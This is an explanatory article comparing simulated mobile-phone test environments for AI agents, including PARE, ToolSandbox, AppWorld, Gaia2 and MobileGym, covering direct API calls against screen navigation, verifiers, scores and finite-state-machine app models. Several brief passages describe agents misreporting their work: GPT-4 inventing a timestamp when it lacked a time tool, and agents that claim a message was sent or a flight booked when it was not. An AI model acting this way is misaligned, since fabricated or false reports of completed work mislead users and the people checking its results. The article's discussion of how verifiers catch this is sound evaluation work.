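# Simulated mobile-app environments for testing AI agents: stepping through screens versus calling APIs directly

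## How an AI agent is tested on a simulated phone

A simulated phone is a program that behaves enough like a smartphone to run tests on. It holds invented contacts, conversations and calendar entries, and messages sent from it don't reach anyone. Researchers use simulated phones to test AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. They test how well an agent handles everyday phone tasks before anyone uses it on a real device.

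An agent can use a phone app by calling the app's functions directly, as one program calls another, or by tapping and typing on the screens a person would use. Test environments differ mainly in which of these methods they offer, and to whom.

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put two language models on the same simulated phone in an environment called PARE. One plays the phone's owner and has to move through the apps' list, detail and edit screens. The other is the assistant under test, which calls functions directly and never has to navigate these screens. A PARE score is therefore not evidence of how well an agent navigates apps.

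### What a test consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that shows it the available actions, carries out the one the model picks and returns the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program a harness and points out that a test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together. In PARE, both language models follow a common pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning, requests a single action and waits for the result before continuing.

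An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that an app offers to other programs. A direct API call is a single structured request that runs one of these functions immediately, whatever screen the app is showing. It consists of a function name and arguments, for example `send_message` with a phone number and a text. "Tool call" is a wider term for any action that a model requests in this structured form, which in PARE includes actions such as opening an app. Researchers use "flat API" for an interface that offers every function of every app at all times.

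The environment is everything that the agent acts on. PARE extends Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform, which *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. An ARE environment consists of apps, a clock and a set of rules. Each app stores its own data and has some tools that only read the data and others that change it. The environment also produces events of its own, such as a reply from a friend or an email that arrives at a set minute. Each test, called a scenario, specifies the starting data, the schedule of events and how the result is checked.

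The back-end state is all the data the apps store. The screen state is where the user currently is in an app. Opening a conversation changes the screen state but not the stored messages, while sending a reply adds to them.

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the task. Verifiers for phone tasks mostly inspect the back-end state, since an agent's own report is unreliable. Anthropic, which calls verifiers "graders", gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked. Success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

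Language models also behave differently from one run to the next, so researchers run each task several times and need the same starting point for every run. This is one reason for simulating the phone. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *MobileGym* that when researchers test on commercial apps with live accounts, they cannot easily read out an account balance or an order, and they cannot reset the app, because part of its data sits on the company's servers. The agent may also make a mistake that cannot be undone, such as sending a real message or transferring real money.

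Many tests add a simulated user, a language model that plays the phone's owner and has instructions about what the owner wants. What this user can do varies widely. In Apple's *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), the simulated user talks to the agent but cannot operate the phone, and its only tool ends the conversation. PARE's simulated user does operate the phone, and most of what is new in PARE follows from that.

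### One message, two routes

The small task "Send a text message to Jane confirming I'll be there" comes from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a Google test environment that runs real Android apps on an emulated phone. Suppose Jane is a known contact and a conversation with her already exists.

With direct API calls, the task takes two calls, whichever app is open. The first searches the conversations and returns an identifier for the one with Jane. The second sends the message, with that identifier and the text as its arguments. The agent has to pick the right functions, copy the identifier correctly and write a sensible message.

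To do the same task through screens, according to Nathani and colleagues, a user must open the Messages app, search for the conversation, open it and then send the message. The steps must happen in this order because the send action appears only after the user has opened a conversation.

The difference between two steps and four looks small because PARE's steps are coarse. Each is a named action such as "open conversation". In AndroidWorld, the agent receives a screenshot and a text list of the elements on the screen, and it acts by tapping, swiping and typing. To search for Jane there, the agent may have to tap the search field, type her name and tap the right result, and it can make a mistake at each point.

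Both routes end with one new message in the phone's database. AndroidWorld verifies this kind of task with a short function, `message_exists`, which searches the messaging database for the right number and text. Lu and colleagues run a similar check, requiring an exact match on the phone number and a loose one on the wording. Neither check depends on how the message got there, so in principle one verifier can serve both kinds of agent.

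This kind of check can miss mistakes, though. If the agent first wrote to the wrong person and then to Jane, the check still passes because the message to Jane exists. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the complete state of their simulated phone before and after the task, and report any change the task did not call for.

An agent that calls functions directly avoids the screens but still has to deal with the phone's state, so a task can be harder than the two-step version suggests. In ToolSandbox's variant of the task, the phone's cellular service is off. The agent looks up the contact, calls `send_message` and gets a connection error. It then has to work out that it should turn the service on and try again. In a harder variant, the phone is in low battery mode, which prevents the agent from turning on the service until it turns that mode off. The user doesn't tell the agent about either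 setting.

Both routes also exist on phones that people can buy. *The intelligent OS making AI agents more helpful for Android apps* (Android Developers, February 2026) describes both. With AppFunctions, an app's developer declares functions that an assistant such as Google's Gemini can find and run directly. For apps without this integration, a second framework lets the assistant operate the app's own screens, and the developer writes no code. *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) reports an early case of direct calls, a private preview in which the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk offers sending a message as a function.

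Gemini operates an app by tapping through it on a virtual screen as far as the checkout, then leaves the final confirmation to the owner. It started in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. By November, Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, counted 114 apps on Google's list of supported apps in the stable version of Android and another 20 in a test version. Gemini cannot yet operate some of the listed apps, including Microsoft Word and Outlook.

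### Who does the work in the test

When Jane's message is used as a test item, the designer has to decide who sends it and how. Current environments divide the work in three ways.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent calls APIs. A simulated or scripted user asks the agent to send the message, and the agent makes the two calls. ToolSandbox and Gaia2, the benchmark that Meta built on ARE, both work this way. A good score shows that the agent can choose functions, fill in their arguments and put the calls in a workable order, but it doesn't show whether the agent could find the send button on a screen.

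Other environments make the agent operate the screens. Such an agent is called a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface it works through. Two examples are AndroidWorld and the more recent MobileGym, which runs an imitation phone in a web browser and gives the agent only screenshots. AndroidWorld also offers a few functions that bypass the screens, such as `send_text_message`. An agent that uses this function completes Jane's task without opening the Messages app, so it matters which actions the testers had enabled.

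In PARE, one model simulates the user and steps through the screens, while another, the assistant under test, calls APIs. Suppose Jane writes to ask whether the phone's owner is coming on Friday. The simulated user gets a shortened notification, as on a real phone, and opens the Messages app to read the rest. The assistant receives the full text and a record of what the simulated user does. It checks the calendar, finds Friday evening free and offers to confirm. If the simulated user accepts, the assistant sends the reply through an API call.

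PARE and MobileGym both model apps as finite state machines, each with a fixed set of screens and rules for getting from one to another. In MobileGym the agent being scored has to follow those rules, whereas in PARE the agent's simulated user does.

| Environment | How the agent under test acts | What the simulated user does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Direct API calls | Talks to the agent | 34 tools, 1,032 scenarios |
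| Gaia2 | Direct API calls | Gives instructions, cannot use the apps | 12 apps, 101 tools, 1,120 scenarios |
| AndroidWorld | Taps, swipes and typing, plus a few direct functions | No simulated user | 20 apps, 116 task types |
| MobileGym | Screen actions chosen from screenshots | No simulated user | 28 apps, 416 task templates |
| PARE | Direct API calls | Steps through screens, accepts or rejects offers of help | 9 apps with screens, 143 scenarios |

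### Who built PARE, and for what

PARE appeared in April 2026. Researchers at UC Santa Barbara, Apple and the University of Washington, along with one independent researcher, built it to test proactive assistants, which infer a need and propose help without being asked. In their example, a phone's owner has a half-finished shopping list and gets a text from a roommate saying the soap has run out. A proactive assistant connects the two and makes sure soap goes on the list, while an ordinary, reactive assistant does nothing until the owner asks.

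A reactive assistant is fairly easy to test because the test can begin with a request. A proactive assistant gets no request and has to rely on incoming messages and the owner's activity on the phone, so the test needs an owner who uses the phone. Nathani and colleagues found no suitable existing tool. ARE's simulated user could give instructions but could not act on the phone. An earlier test bed for proactive assistants described the user's activities in sentences, with no working apps, and other researchers scored their assistants on fixed sets of recorded examples. None of these let an assistant's offer change what the user did next, which Nathani and colleagues consider disqualifying because people behave differently depending on what their assistant does.

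The simulated owner steps through screens so that the assistant has enough to observe. With the flat API that agents already had, the owner would handle Jane's message in two calls, and the assistant would see very little.

While the assistant observes, it can read data in any app, but otherwise it can only wait or make a proposal. It can use the functions that change data only after the simulated user accepts the proposal. In the soap example, the assistant has to offer to add the soap before it can add it.

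In PARE, the simulated user sees each screen only as text, which gives the names of the current app and screen and lists the actions available there. Neither model has to recognise a button or read a layout, and Nathani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

The PARE paper defends treating the user and the assistant differently as realistic, because a person can do only what the current screen allows, while an assistant on the same phone can reach any function through the back end. The claim about people is hard to dispute, but assistants on phones now on sale do not yet have that much access. In May 2026 McCullough reported that 25 apps had uses that run through AppFunctions, and for many others Gemini still has to tap through the screens as a user would. In PARE, every app has already opened its functions to the assistant, so the assistant is never tested on an app that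 has not.

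## Direct API calls: from single-call tests to apps that remember

"Tool use benchmark" can refer to at least three kinds of test. Some score a single function call in isolation. In others, the agent makes many calls to apps that store data, and each call can change what later calls return. PARE's simulated user works with a third kind of interface, where the available actions depend on which screen is open. Models that handle single calls almost perfectly often do much worse once the apps store data, so a "tool use" score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

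### Scoring a single call

The best-known single-call test is the early Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio Benchmark* reports that the Berkeley group had trained its own function-calling model, Gorilla, and needed a way to measure how good such models were. When the software developer Willison (2024) linked to the leaderboard in March 2024, Gorilla was the only non-proprietary model in its top ten.

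An item in a test like this has a request, descriptions of one or more functions, and a reference answer. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a five-year compounding return. The model has to find the function `calculate_compound_interest` and fill in the principal, interest rate and time frame. For $10,000 at 4%, the reference might be `calculate_compound_interest(principal=10000, rate=0.04, years=5)`.

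The verifier parses the model's answer into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the call into the function name, argument names and values, and then compares it with the reference. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this comparison allows differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. A model passes if it puts the rate before the principal, but fails if it gives the years as the text "5" instead of a number, or gives the rate as 4.

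This kind of check doesn't need to run the function, so nobody has to build working software behind it. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, point out that the method scales easily to thousands of functions. In 2024, Lu and colleagues counted 1,193 functions in BFCL and 34 in their own benchmark, ToolSandbox. But ToolSandbox needed an average of 3.8 calls per test case, against 0.78 in BFCL. The BFCL average is probably below one because in some items no function fits the request, and the right answer is to call nothing.

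A single-call test can show whether a model picks the right function from several, finds the arguments in the request and converts them to the right type. If none of the functions is suitable, it can also show whether the model avoids calling any of them. But the model never has to deal with the result of a call, such as an identifier needed for the next call, an error message or a change to the data.

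These gaps matter because good models have little room left to improve on single calls. Patil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the leading models excelled at them, while memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also notes that a model can score near the maximum on BFCL's expert-written single calls and still fail the benchmark's multi-turn tasks.

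### What the Berkeley leaderboard tests now

BFCL has changed so much that its name is a poor guide to what a score means. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a page in the documentation of a testing toolkit, gives the current formula:

Overall score = 40% agentic tasks + 30% multi-turn tasks + 10% live + 10% non-live + 10% hallucination

The agentic tasks involve searching the web and storing information for later use. "Live" items are single requests contributed by users, and "non-live" items are single requests written by experts. The hallucination items test whether the model refrains from calling irrelevant functions. Single requests account for only 30% of the total.

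In EvalScope's sample run, the model Qwen-Plus scored 85% on both the live and the non-live items, but 37.5% on the multi-turn tasks and 36% on the agentic ones, for an overall score of 52%. The run used only ten items per subtask, so it is weak evidence of Qwen-Plus's ability.

*RC-GRPO* (2026) describes the simulated back ends that the Berkeley team built for the multi-turn tasks, including a file system, a social network and a support-ticket system. The 200 underlying tasks typically have three to ten turns, and each comes in four variants: a basic version and versions with a missing function, a missing parameter or a very long context. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) explains that a task counts as correct only if the back-end state and the responses pass their checks at every turn, so an agent that puts a file in the wrong folder early on fails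 even if its later calls are correct.

The official leaderboard is no longer a good place to look up the newest models. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, found in late October 2026 that the Berkeley team had last updated it on April 12. The best version 4 score LLM Reference lists is 77.5%.

### ToolSandbox: dependencies the user never mentions

Some ToolSandbox tasks, like the blocked text message described earlier, depend on a phone setting the user never mentions. Looking up a stock requires Wi-Fi, and finding the current location requires location services. Overall, 44% of the tools read, depend on or change such settings or other stored data.

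Two other categories of task are difficult for different reasons. In one, the agent has to convert what the user said into a form that a function accepts. To turn "this Friday" into a date, for instance, it must first find out today's date. In the other, Lu and colleagues withhold a necessary tool, and the agent should recognise that it cannot do the task. GPT-4 failed one such scenario. It had no way to look up the current time, so it made up a timestamp and used it in a calculation.

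Because an agent can complete most of these tasks in several ways, a fixed list of reference calls would penalise some correct solutions. Lu and colleagues instead define milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The blocked text message has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after turning on the service.
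3. After both of those, the agent has called `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The verifier matches the agent's run to the milestones in the way that gives the highest score while respecting the required order. Each match gets a similarity between 0 and 1, and the verifier averages them. If the run hits a minefield, the total becomes zero:

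score = average milestone similarity × (1 if no minefield, otherwise 0)

In ToolSandbox, an agent that matches three milestones perfectly and misses a fourth completely scores 0.75, even if the milestone it misses is the message itself. A ToolSandbox average is therefore not the percentage of tasks completed.

In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o came first with 73.0 and Claude 3 Opus second with 69.2. Those models are long out of date, but one of their mistakes shows what single-call tests miss. On the tasks with hidden dependencies, GPT-4 scored 69.2, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. GPT-4 tended to issue several calls at once even when one depended on another, like sending a text while the service is still being switched on. A call that was correct on its own could fail because it was made too early.

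The scenarios with a missing tool also produced an odd ranking. The small model Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, mainly because Mistral often failed to call tools at all. Lu and colleagues rightly treat Mistral's high score as a side effect of that failure rather than an achievement.

More recent results use modified versions of the test. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 282 tool-use episodes in the BFCL and ToolSandbox simulators. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99 on the easy episodes, 88 on the medium and 66 on the hard. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's 73.0, because they combine the two simulators and the model chose each action from a menu instead of writing the call itself. They do suggest that a strong 2026 model can still fail long sequences of calls.

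Small models score lower. On 207 ToolSandbox scenarios, *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* reports unassisted scores of 0.46 for Qwen3-8B and 0.58 for Gemma 4 E4B.

### AppWorld: checking the data, including what should not change

AppWorld, also from 2024, covers more apps and has longer tasks. It simulates nine everyday apps with 457 APIs, and *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) reports 750 tasks built from 250 scenarios. The apps contain the digital activity of about 100 invented people, according to Princeton's leaderboard page, *AppWorld Challenge*. Agents usually write code that calls the APIs, so a single step can search a list and process every entry in it.

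A scenario is a template for several similar tasks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of buying a shirt on Amazon, with the colour and size left open. A setup program picks the user, fills in the blanks and adjusts a copy of the database so the task makes sense. An evaluation program specifies how to judge the outcome. A third program solves the task through the same APIs, which proves that a solution exists.

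AppWorld's tasks need 9.5 different APIs on average and up to 26, and *ToolSearcher* (2026) notes that many have more than one valid sequence of calls. The verifier therefore checks the data left in the apps with unit tests, short programs that each check one condition. According to *CauProphet* (2026), the benchmark checks changes to the apps' data as well as task completion, so, like MobileGym, it can catch an agent that buys the right shirt but also cancels an old order.

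Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply a precise version of this idea to workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. They copy every database table before and after the agent's run and sort the differences into records added, deleted and modified. The verifier compares these with the changes the task requires and can also forbid specific side effects. They argue that matching the agent's calls against an expected sequence is brittle because it rejects equally good alternatives and doesn't guarantee that the intended change took place.

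*TaReD* (2026) describes the two main scores that researchers report for AppWorld. Task goal completion is the share of tasks the agent passes. Scenario goal completion is the share of scenarios in which it passes every variant. If one variant asks for a red shirt and another for a blue one, an agent that buys only the red shirt gets no credit for that scenario.

Scores have risen quickly. In the public leaderboard data in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 passed 18% of tasks, one using GPT-4.1 passed 62% and one using the much smaller Qwen3-14B passed 73%. Much of the small model's lead probably comes from its training for such tasks or from the program around it.

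Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)* lists results on the easier of AppWorld's two test sets. The best, from March 2026, is 91.2% of tasks and 89.5% of scenarios completed. The failures must be concentrated in a few scenarios that the agent cannot do in any variant, because if they were spread at random, an agent with that task score would pass all three variants of a scenario only about 76% of the time.

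### ARE: a phone that changes while the agent works

In ToolSandbox and AppWorld, the phone changes only when the agent acts. Meta built ARE, the platform PARE is built on, to remove this restriction, because messages on a real phone arrive while an assistant is busy with something else.

Developers write each function of an ARE app in Python, and the platform turns it into a tool description that a language model can read. They label each tool "read" or "write", a distinction that Gaia2's verifier relies on. Each tool also belongs to a role (agent, user or environment), so the user can have tools that the agent doesn't. Meta's paper on the platform, *ARE* (2025), explains that the apps keep their data inside the simulation instead of in outside databases, which makes experiments easier to reproduce.

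In ARE, the agent's tool calls and the user's messages count as events too. Researchers can schedule an event for a fixed time or make it depend on other events, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent writes. Some events are conditional, such as a cancellation that happens only if the agent has booked a ride. Others check the agent's progress and can end the run, for instance if the agent has not booked a ride within 30 seconds of the request. The platform logs every event, so researchers can replay a run and find where it went wrong.

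The simulated clock runs in real time while the model works out its next action, so if that takes two minutes, a friend may have replied in the meantime. When the agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so hours of simulated time can pass in minutes. The clock stops after the agent reports back to the user and starts again when the user answers.

The agent learns of events through notifications, which have three levels. The lowest covers only messages from the user, the middle adds emails, other messages and calendar events, and the highest covers all events. An agent that gets no notification can still check the inbox, so researchers can use the setting to study how much an agent does without a prompt.

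One of Meta's examples combines these parts. A user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother. The agent messages her in the Chats app and tells the user it has asked. The user then tells the agent to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is checking Chats for a reply, the mother emails the password. A notification appears, and the agent has to stop searching Chats, open the email and forward the password.

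### Gaia2: seven categories and a check on every change

Gaia2 consists of scenarios like this one. Human annotators wrote 800 of them across ten versions of the simulated phone, each with its own owner, contacts, emails and appointments. Each phone holds between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, about as much text as several long novels. The other 320 scenarios come from running 160 of these twice more, once with random disturbances and once with other agents controlling the apps.

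The simulated user in Gaia2 can exchange messages with the agent but cannot operate the apps, so the agent can learn what the user wants only from messages and stored data. In τ²-bench, the simulated user has tools too.

The verifier compares the agent's write actions with a minimal set of correct ones from the annotators. Read actions are free, so an agent can search as much as it likes within the limit of 200 steps. Froger and colleagues check four things:

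- The agent has used the right write tools the right number of times, with the right arguments. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email.
- Actions that depend on others come after them. Independent actions can come in any order.
- Actions with a deadline fall within a set time window.
- No required write action is missing.

On 450 hand-labelled runs, this verifier matched the labels 98% of the time. A language model judging the whole run without these rules matched them 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

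Froger and colleagues consider checking actions more scalable than comparing the final data, and it also shows which action went wrong. Pysklo and colleagues' objection to matching calls still applies in part, although Gaia2 ignores read actions and allows different orders. If the annotators edited a calendar event, an agent that deletes it and creates a corrected one may fail even though the user's calendar is just as good. Comparing the data before and after can instead miss a mistake. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person and then deletes it, the final database can be correct even though the person has already read the message.

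In results Froger and colleagues published in February 2026, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest overall, at 42.1%. The table compares it with Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking. Each figure is the percentage of scenarios passed on a single attempt, averaged over three runs.

| Category | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 57.9 |
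| Search | Gather information and answer a question | 79.6 | 59.8 |
| Ambiguity | Ask when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9 | 24.2 |
| Adaptability | Respond to changes, such as a friend's new proposal | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Time | Act before a deadline | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Noise | Cope with tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 27.7 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 27.9 |
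| Overall | Average of the seven categories | 42.1 | 34.8 |

The highest scores are for execution and search, the skills that ToolSandbox and AppWorld mostly test. Froger and colleagues consider those older benchmarks close to saturated. Both models in the table date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the scores are more useful for showing which categories were hard than for judging today's agents. An average annotator can solve all the tasks, though more slowly than the models.

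GPT-5 scored zero on the Time tasks mostly because it was too slow, not because it was completely unable to handle deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models generated answers, GPT-5 rose from 0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. A test in which the phone waits for the agent could not have revealed this problem. Because speed affects the Time score, the same model could score differently on faster hardware.

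### Stateful data is not a stateful interface

ToolSandbox, AppWorld and Gaia2 are all "stateful", meaning their apps store data and the agent's actions change it. Their interface is still a flat API.

Pysklo and colleagues describe an API as a function that takes a request and the current state, and returns a new state and an output:

f(request, state) → (new state, output)

The state here is the stored data, which affects what a request does but not which requests the agent can make. For example, `send_message` stays on the agent's list of functions when cellular service is off, but calling it returns an error.

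An interface with screens adds screen state, which determines which actions are available. For example, a list of conversations has no send button, so a user looking at it has to work out how to reach a screen that does. An agent with a flat API already has the send action available, but if the call fails, it has to work out why.

Whether a simulated app stores data is a separate design choice from whether agents must step through its screens. In PARE, for example, the assistant and the simulated user share the same data, but only the user has to step through screens.

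### One task written both ways

Even without screens, a test that stores data between calls can catch different mistakes than a test of a single call. The following request gives the exact number and wording, so a single-call test can score it fairly.

| | Single-call item | Stateful item |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Text 555-0142: "I'll be there" | The same |
| Functions offered | `send_message`, `set_cellular_service` | The same |
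| Starting data | None | Cellular service is off, no messages to this number |
| What the verifier checks | The function name and arguments of one call | The messages and settings after the run |
| Condition for passing | `send_message` with this number and text | Exactly one new message with this number and text, service on, no other changes |

Suppose the agent responds with `send_message(phone_number="555-0142", content="I'll be there")`. In the single-call item, this call matches the reference, so the agent passes. In the stateful item, the simulated phone runs the call and returns a connection error. If the agent overlooks the error and tells the user the message is on its way, it fails because the verifier finds no new message in the database.

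The stateful item also catches an agent that recovers from the error by turning on the service, sends the message, and then sends it again to be safe. The verifier finds two new messages where the task calls for one, even though each `send_message` call on its own matches the single-call reference.

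## Apps as state machines: list, detail and edit screens

PARE models each app as a finite state machine (FSM), so the actions available to its simulated user change with the screen. The Contacts app is small enough to describe in full, and it also shows where the word "finite" is inaccurate.

### Definition and origins

An FSM for an app has four parts:

M = (S, A, δ, s₀)

- S is a finite set of states, here the app's screens.
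- A is a finite set of actions.
- δ is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state.
- s₀ is the start state, the screen that appears when the user first opens the app.

The transition function doesn't have to cover every combination of state and action. If δ has no value for a screen and an action, the user cannot take that action there. The state-dependent action set of a screen s is therefore:

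A(s) = all actions a for which δ(s, a) has a value

As a state machine, a flat API has only one state. Every action is available in that state and leads back to it.

Textbook definitions of state machines often include a set of final states that mark success. An app doesn't need them, because no screen in a contacts app means "task complete". In a test environment, the verifier checks whether the task is complete.

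Interface designers used such models long before smartphones. In 1969 David Parnas proposed describing the user's side of an interactive system with state transition diagrams. A single flat diagram becomes unmanageable for a large interface, so David Harel's statecharts (1987) allow states inside other states and machines that run side by side. Software testers derive test cases from the same models, since every path through the machine is a sequence of actions to try.

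The states don't have to correspond to pictures. *Developing user interfaces using scxml statecharts* describes a project whose developers kept an interface's logic separate from its artwork, because one logical state could have several visual versions. They also expected to test the interface's flow automatically, without the graphics. PARE presents its screens only as text, so it has the logic without the artwork.

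### The Contacts app, screen by screen

PARE's Contacts app has three states. It starts in List, which shows the contacts page by page. Detail shows one contact, and Edit lets the user change that contact's information.

| Screen | Actions that only read | Actions that lead to another screen | Actions that change stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | List contacts, search contacts, view current user | Open contact → Detail | Create contact |
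| Detail | View contact | Start edit contact → Edit | Delete contact |
| Edit | View contact | Update contact → Detail | Update contact |

"Update contact" appears twice because it both saves the new information and returns the user to the Detail screen. Deleting a contact presumably also moves the user to another screen, since the Detail screen no longer has a contact to show.

The combinations of screen and action missing from the table matter as much as the ones in it. A user on the list screen cannot edit or delete anyone, and a user on the Edit screen cannot search for someone else.

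Suppose Jane has a new phone number, her identifier in the app is C001, and the user starts on the home screen. The user can change the number like this:

| Step | Action | Screen afterwards | Jane's stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open_app("Contacts")` | List | Old |
| 2 | `search_contacts("Jane")` | List | Old |
| 3 | `open_contact("C001")` | Detail for C001 | Old |
| 4 | `start_edit_contact()` | Edit for C001 | Old |
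| 5 | `update_contact(phone="555-0199")` | Detail for C001 | New |
| 6 | `go_home()` | Home screen | New |

Five of the six steps are navigation steps, because they change the screen state. Of these, only step 5 also changes the stored data. The search in step 2 changes neither, but the user needs it to learn Jane's identifier.

A verifier that inspects only the back-end state cannot detect whether a user has reached the Edit screen or has yet to open the app, or whether the user returned to the home screen after saving. Making the same change to Jane's number with direct API calls takes one call to find her and one to update the number.

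### Nine apps on one phone

PARE has nine apps with screens:

| App | Screens |
|---|---|
| Contacts | List, Detail, Edit |
| Reminder | List, Detail, Edit |
| Calendar | Agenda, Detail, Edit |
| Note | Folders, List, Detail, Edit |
| Email | Mailbox, Detail, Compose |
| Messaging | List, Opened |
| Apartment | Home, Search, Saved, Detail |
| Cab | Home, Options, Quote, Ride |
| Shopping | Home, Product, Variant, Cart, Orders, OrderDetail |

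Contacts, Reminder, Calendar and Note follow the list, detail and edit pattern closely. Cab is more like a procedure. From Home, the user goes to Options to ask for a quotation, then to Quote to see the price and order the ride. Ordering leads to Ride, and cancelling there leads back to Home. A user who has already booked a ride can also open it directly from Home.

A system layer connects the apps through three actions. `open_app` starts an app and works only from the home screen. `switch_app` moves from any screen to an app that the user has already opened. `go_home` returns to the home screen from any other screen. An opened app stays in the background on its current screen, so if the user leaves Contacts at Jane's Edit screen to check an email, switching back returns to that Edit screen.

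The nine apps have only 32 screens between them. But each open app keeps its own place, so a phone with all nine open can be in 62,208 different combinations of screens (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 × 2 × 4), too many to draw as a single diagram. Describing the phone as nine small machines under a system layer is practical for the reason Harel gave.

The simulated user can answer the assistant from any screen. When a proposal is pending, PARE adds "accept proposal" and "reject proposal" to the user's actions, so a user writing an email can answer without leaving the draft.

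### What makes up the state of the phone

The screen is only one part of what PARE tracks. Its formal description divides the state of the whole phone into four parts:

S = S_app × S_global × S_db × S_history

The multiplication sign means that a complete state combines one value from each part. After step 4 of the example, the parts look like this:

- S_app, the current screen, is Edit for contact C001.
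- S_global, the app in the foreground, is Contacts.
- S_db, the stored data, contains every contact, email, appointment and order, including Jane's old number.
- S_history contains recent actions and notifications, along with a navigation stack, which records the screens the user has come through.

PARE's mathematical model distinguishes the user from the assistant by the actions available to each. The user's app actions depend on the foreground app and the current screen, while the observing assistant has the same actions in every state.

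Both of them act in each turn, the user first, and PARE's transition function takes both actions into account:

T(state, user's action, assistant's action) → next state

By default this function is deterministic, so the same state and the same two actions always give the same result. Meta warns in the documentation of ARE, the platform under PARE, that two identical calls in a row may return different results. This is consistent with determinism because the state can change between the calls. For example, a search for "Jane" can return one contact now and two after someone adds another Jane, which changes S_db.

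Researchers can also make tools fail at random to test robustness. The same action may then succeed in one run and fail in another, so the state machine is no longer deterministic.

### How finite is it?

The table above lists three screens for Contacts, but each contact has its own Detail and Edit screens. PARE's formal description identifies each Detail screen by its contact, as in `ContactDetail("C001")`. An app with 100 contacts therefore has one List screen, 100 Detail screens and 100 Edit screens, or 201 in total. Adding a contact raises the total to 203.

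A finite state machine (FSM) has a fixed set of states, so a machine that gains two states whenever someone saves a contact is not strictly an FSM. The set of actions is not fixed either, since `search_contacts` accepts any text. The stored data has even more possibilities, since a single contact's ten-digit phone number field can have ten billion values.

PARE has a finite set of screen templates, which the app fills with data. "Detail" is a template and `ContactDetail("C001")` is one instance of it. All Detail screens offer the same actions, so the table needs only three rows, however many contacts there are.

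Counting every possible content of a phone's memory as a state gives a finite number, but one that is useless for design or testing. The templates are useful because a developer can check all 32 for missing or misplaced actions. That check won't show whether `update_contact` writes the new number to the right person, so the developer also has to test the data.

### MobileGym's extended machine

MobileGym, the simulated phone on which the tested agent itself has to navigate, includes the data in the definition. Wu and colleagues call their model an extended finite state machine and define it with seven parts:

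M = (S, Σ, Δ, s₀, D, G, U)

S and s₀ are again the screens and the start state. Σ is the set of user actions, which the simpler definition called A. The additions are D, a set of variables that hold the app's data, G, a set of guards, and U, a set of updates to the data. A guard is a condition that must hold before a transition can happen. The transition function now takes the guard into account and gives an update along with the next screen:

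Δ: S × Σ × G → S × U

Under this definition, "Update contact" leads from Edit to Detail, and its update replaces Jane's old number with the new one in D. The number of screen templates stays at three however much the data grows.

Guards are for actions whose result depends on the data. Wu and colleagues give an example from a user's profile page, where the same button can lead to two different places. In simplified form, the rule is:

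1. If `isFollowing` is false, go to the profile page with a panel of recommendations open.
2. Otherwise, go to the profile page with an "unfollow" menu open.

If the phone's owner doesn't yet follow the person, `isFollowing` is false, so the first case applies and tapping the button opens the recommendations. If an update then sets `isFollowing` to true, the first condition fails and the next tap on the same button opens the "unfollow" menu. An agent that remembers only that the button opens recommendations will mispredict the result of the second tap.

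A plain FSM can also represent this, but it needs two copies of the profile page, one for people the owner follows and one for everyone else. If the page also behaved differently for muted and blocked people, the three yes-or-no conditions would require up to eight copies. With guards, the designer keeps one page and puts the conditions on its transitions.

Other guards in MobileGym depend on what is open. One transition from a book's page works only when no pop-up covers the page, and another only when the comment tab is selected. A guard can also control whether an entry appears, for example by checking whether a book is on the user's shelf.

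PARE describes its apps as finite state machines, without the word "extended", but its model has some features of an extended machine. `ContactDetail("C001")` contains data, "update contact" changes data, and the rule that the user can accept a proposal only while one is pending works like a guard. The two environments are more similar than their names for the model suggest, though MobileGym's definition is more explicit about what each part of the machine holds.

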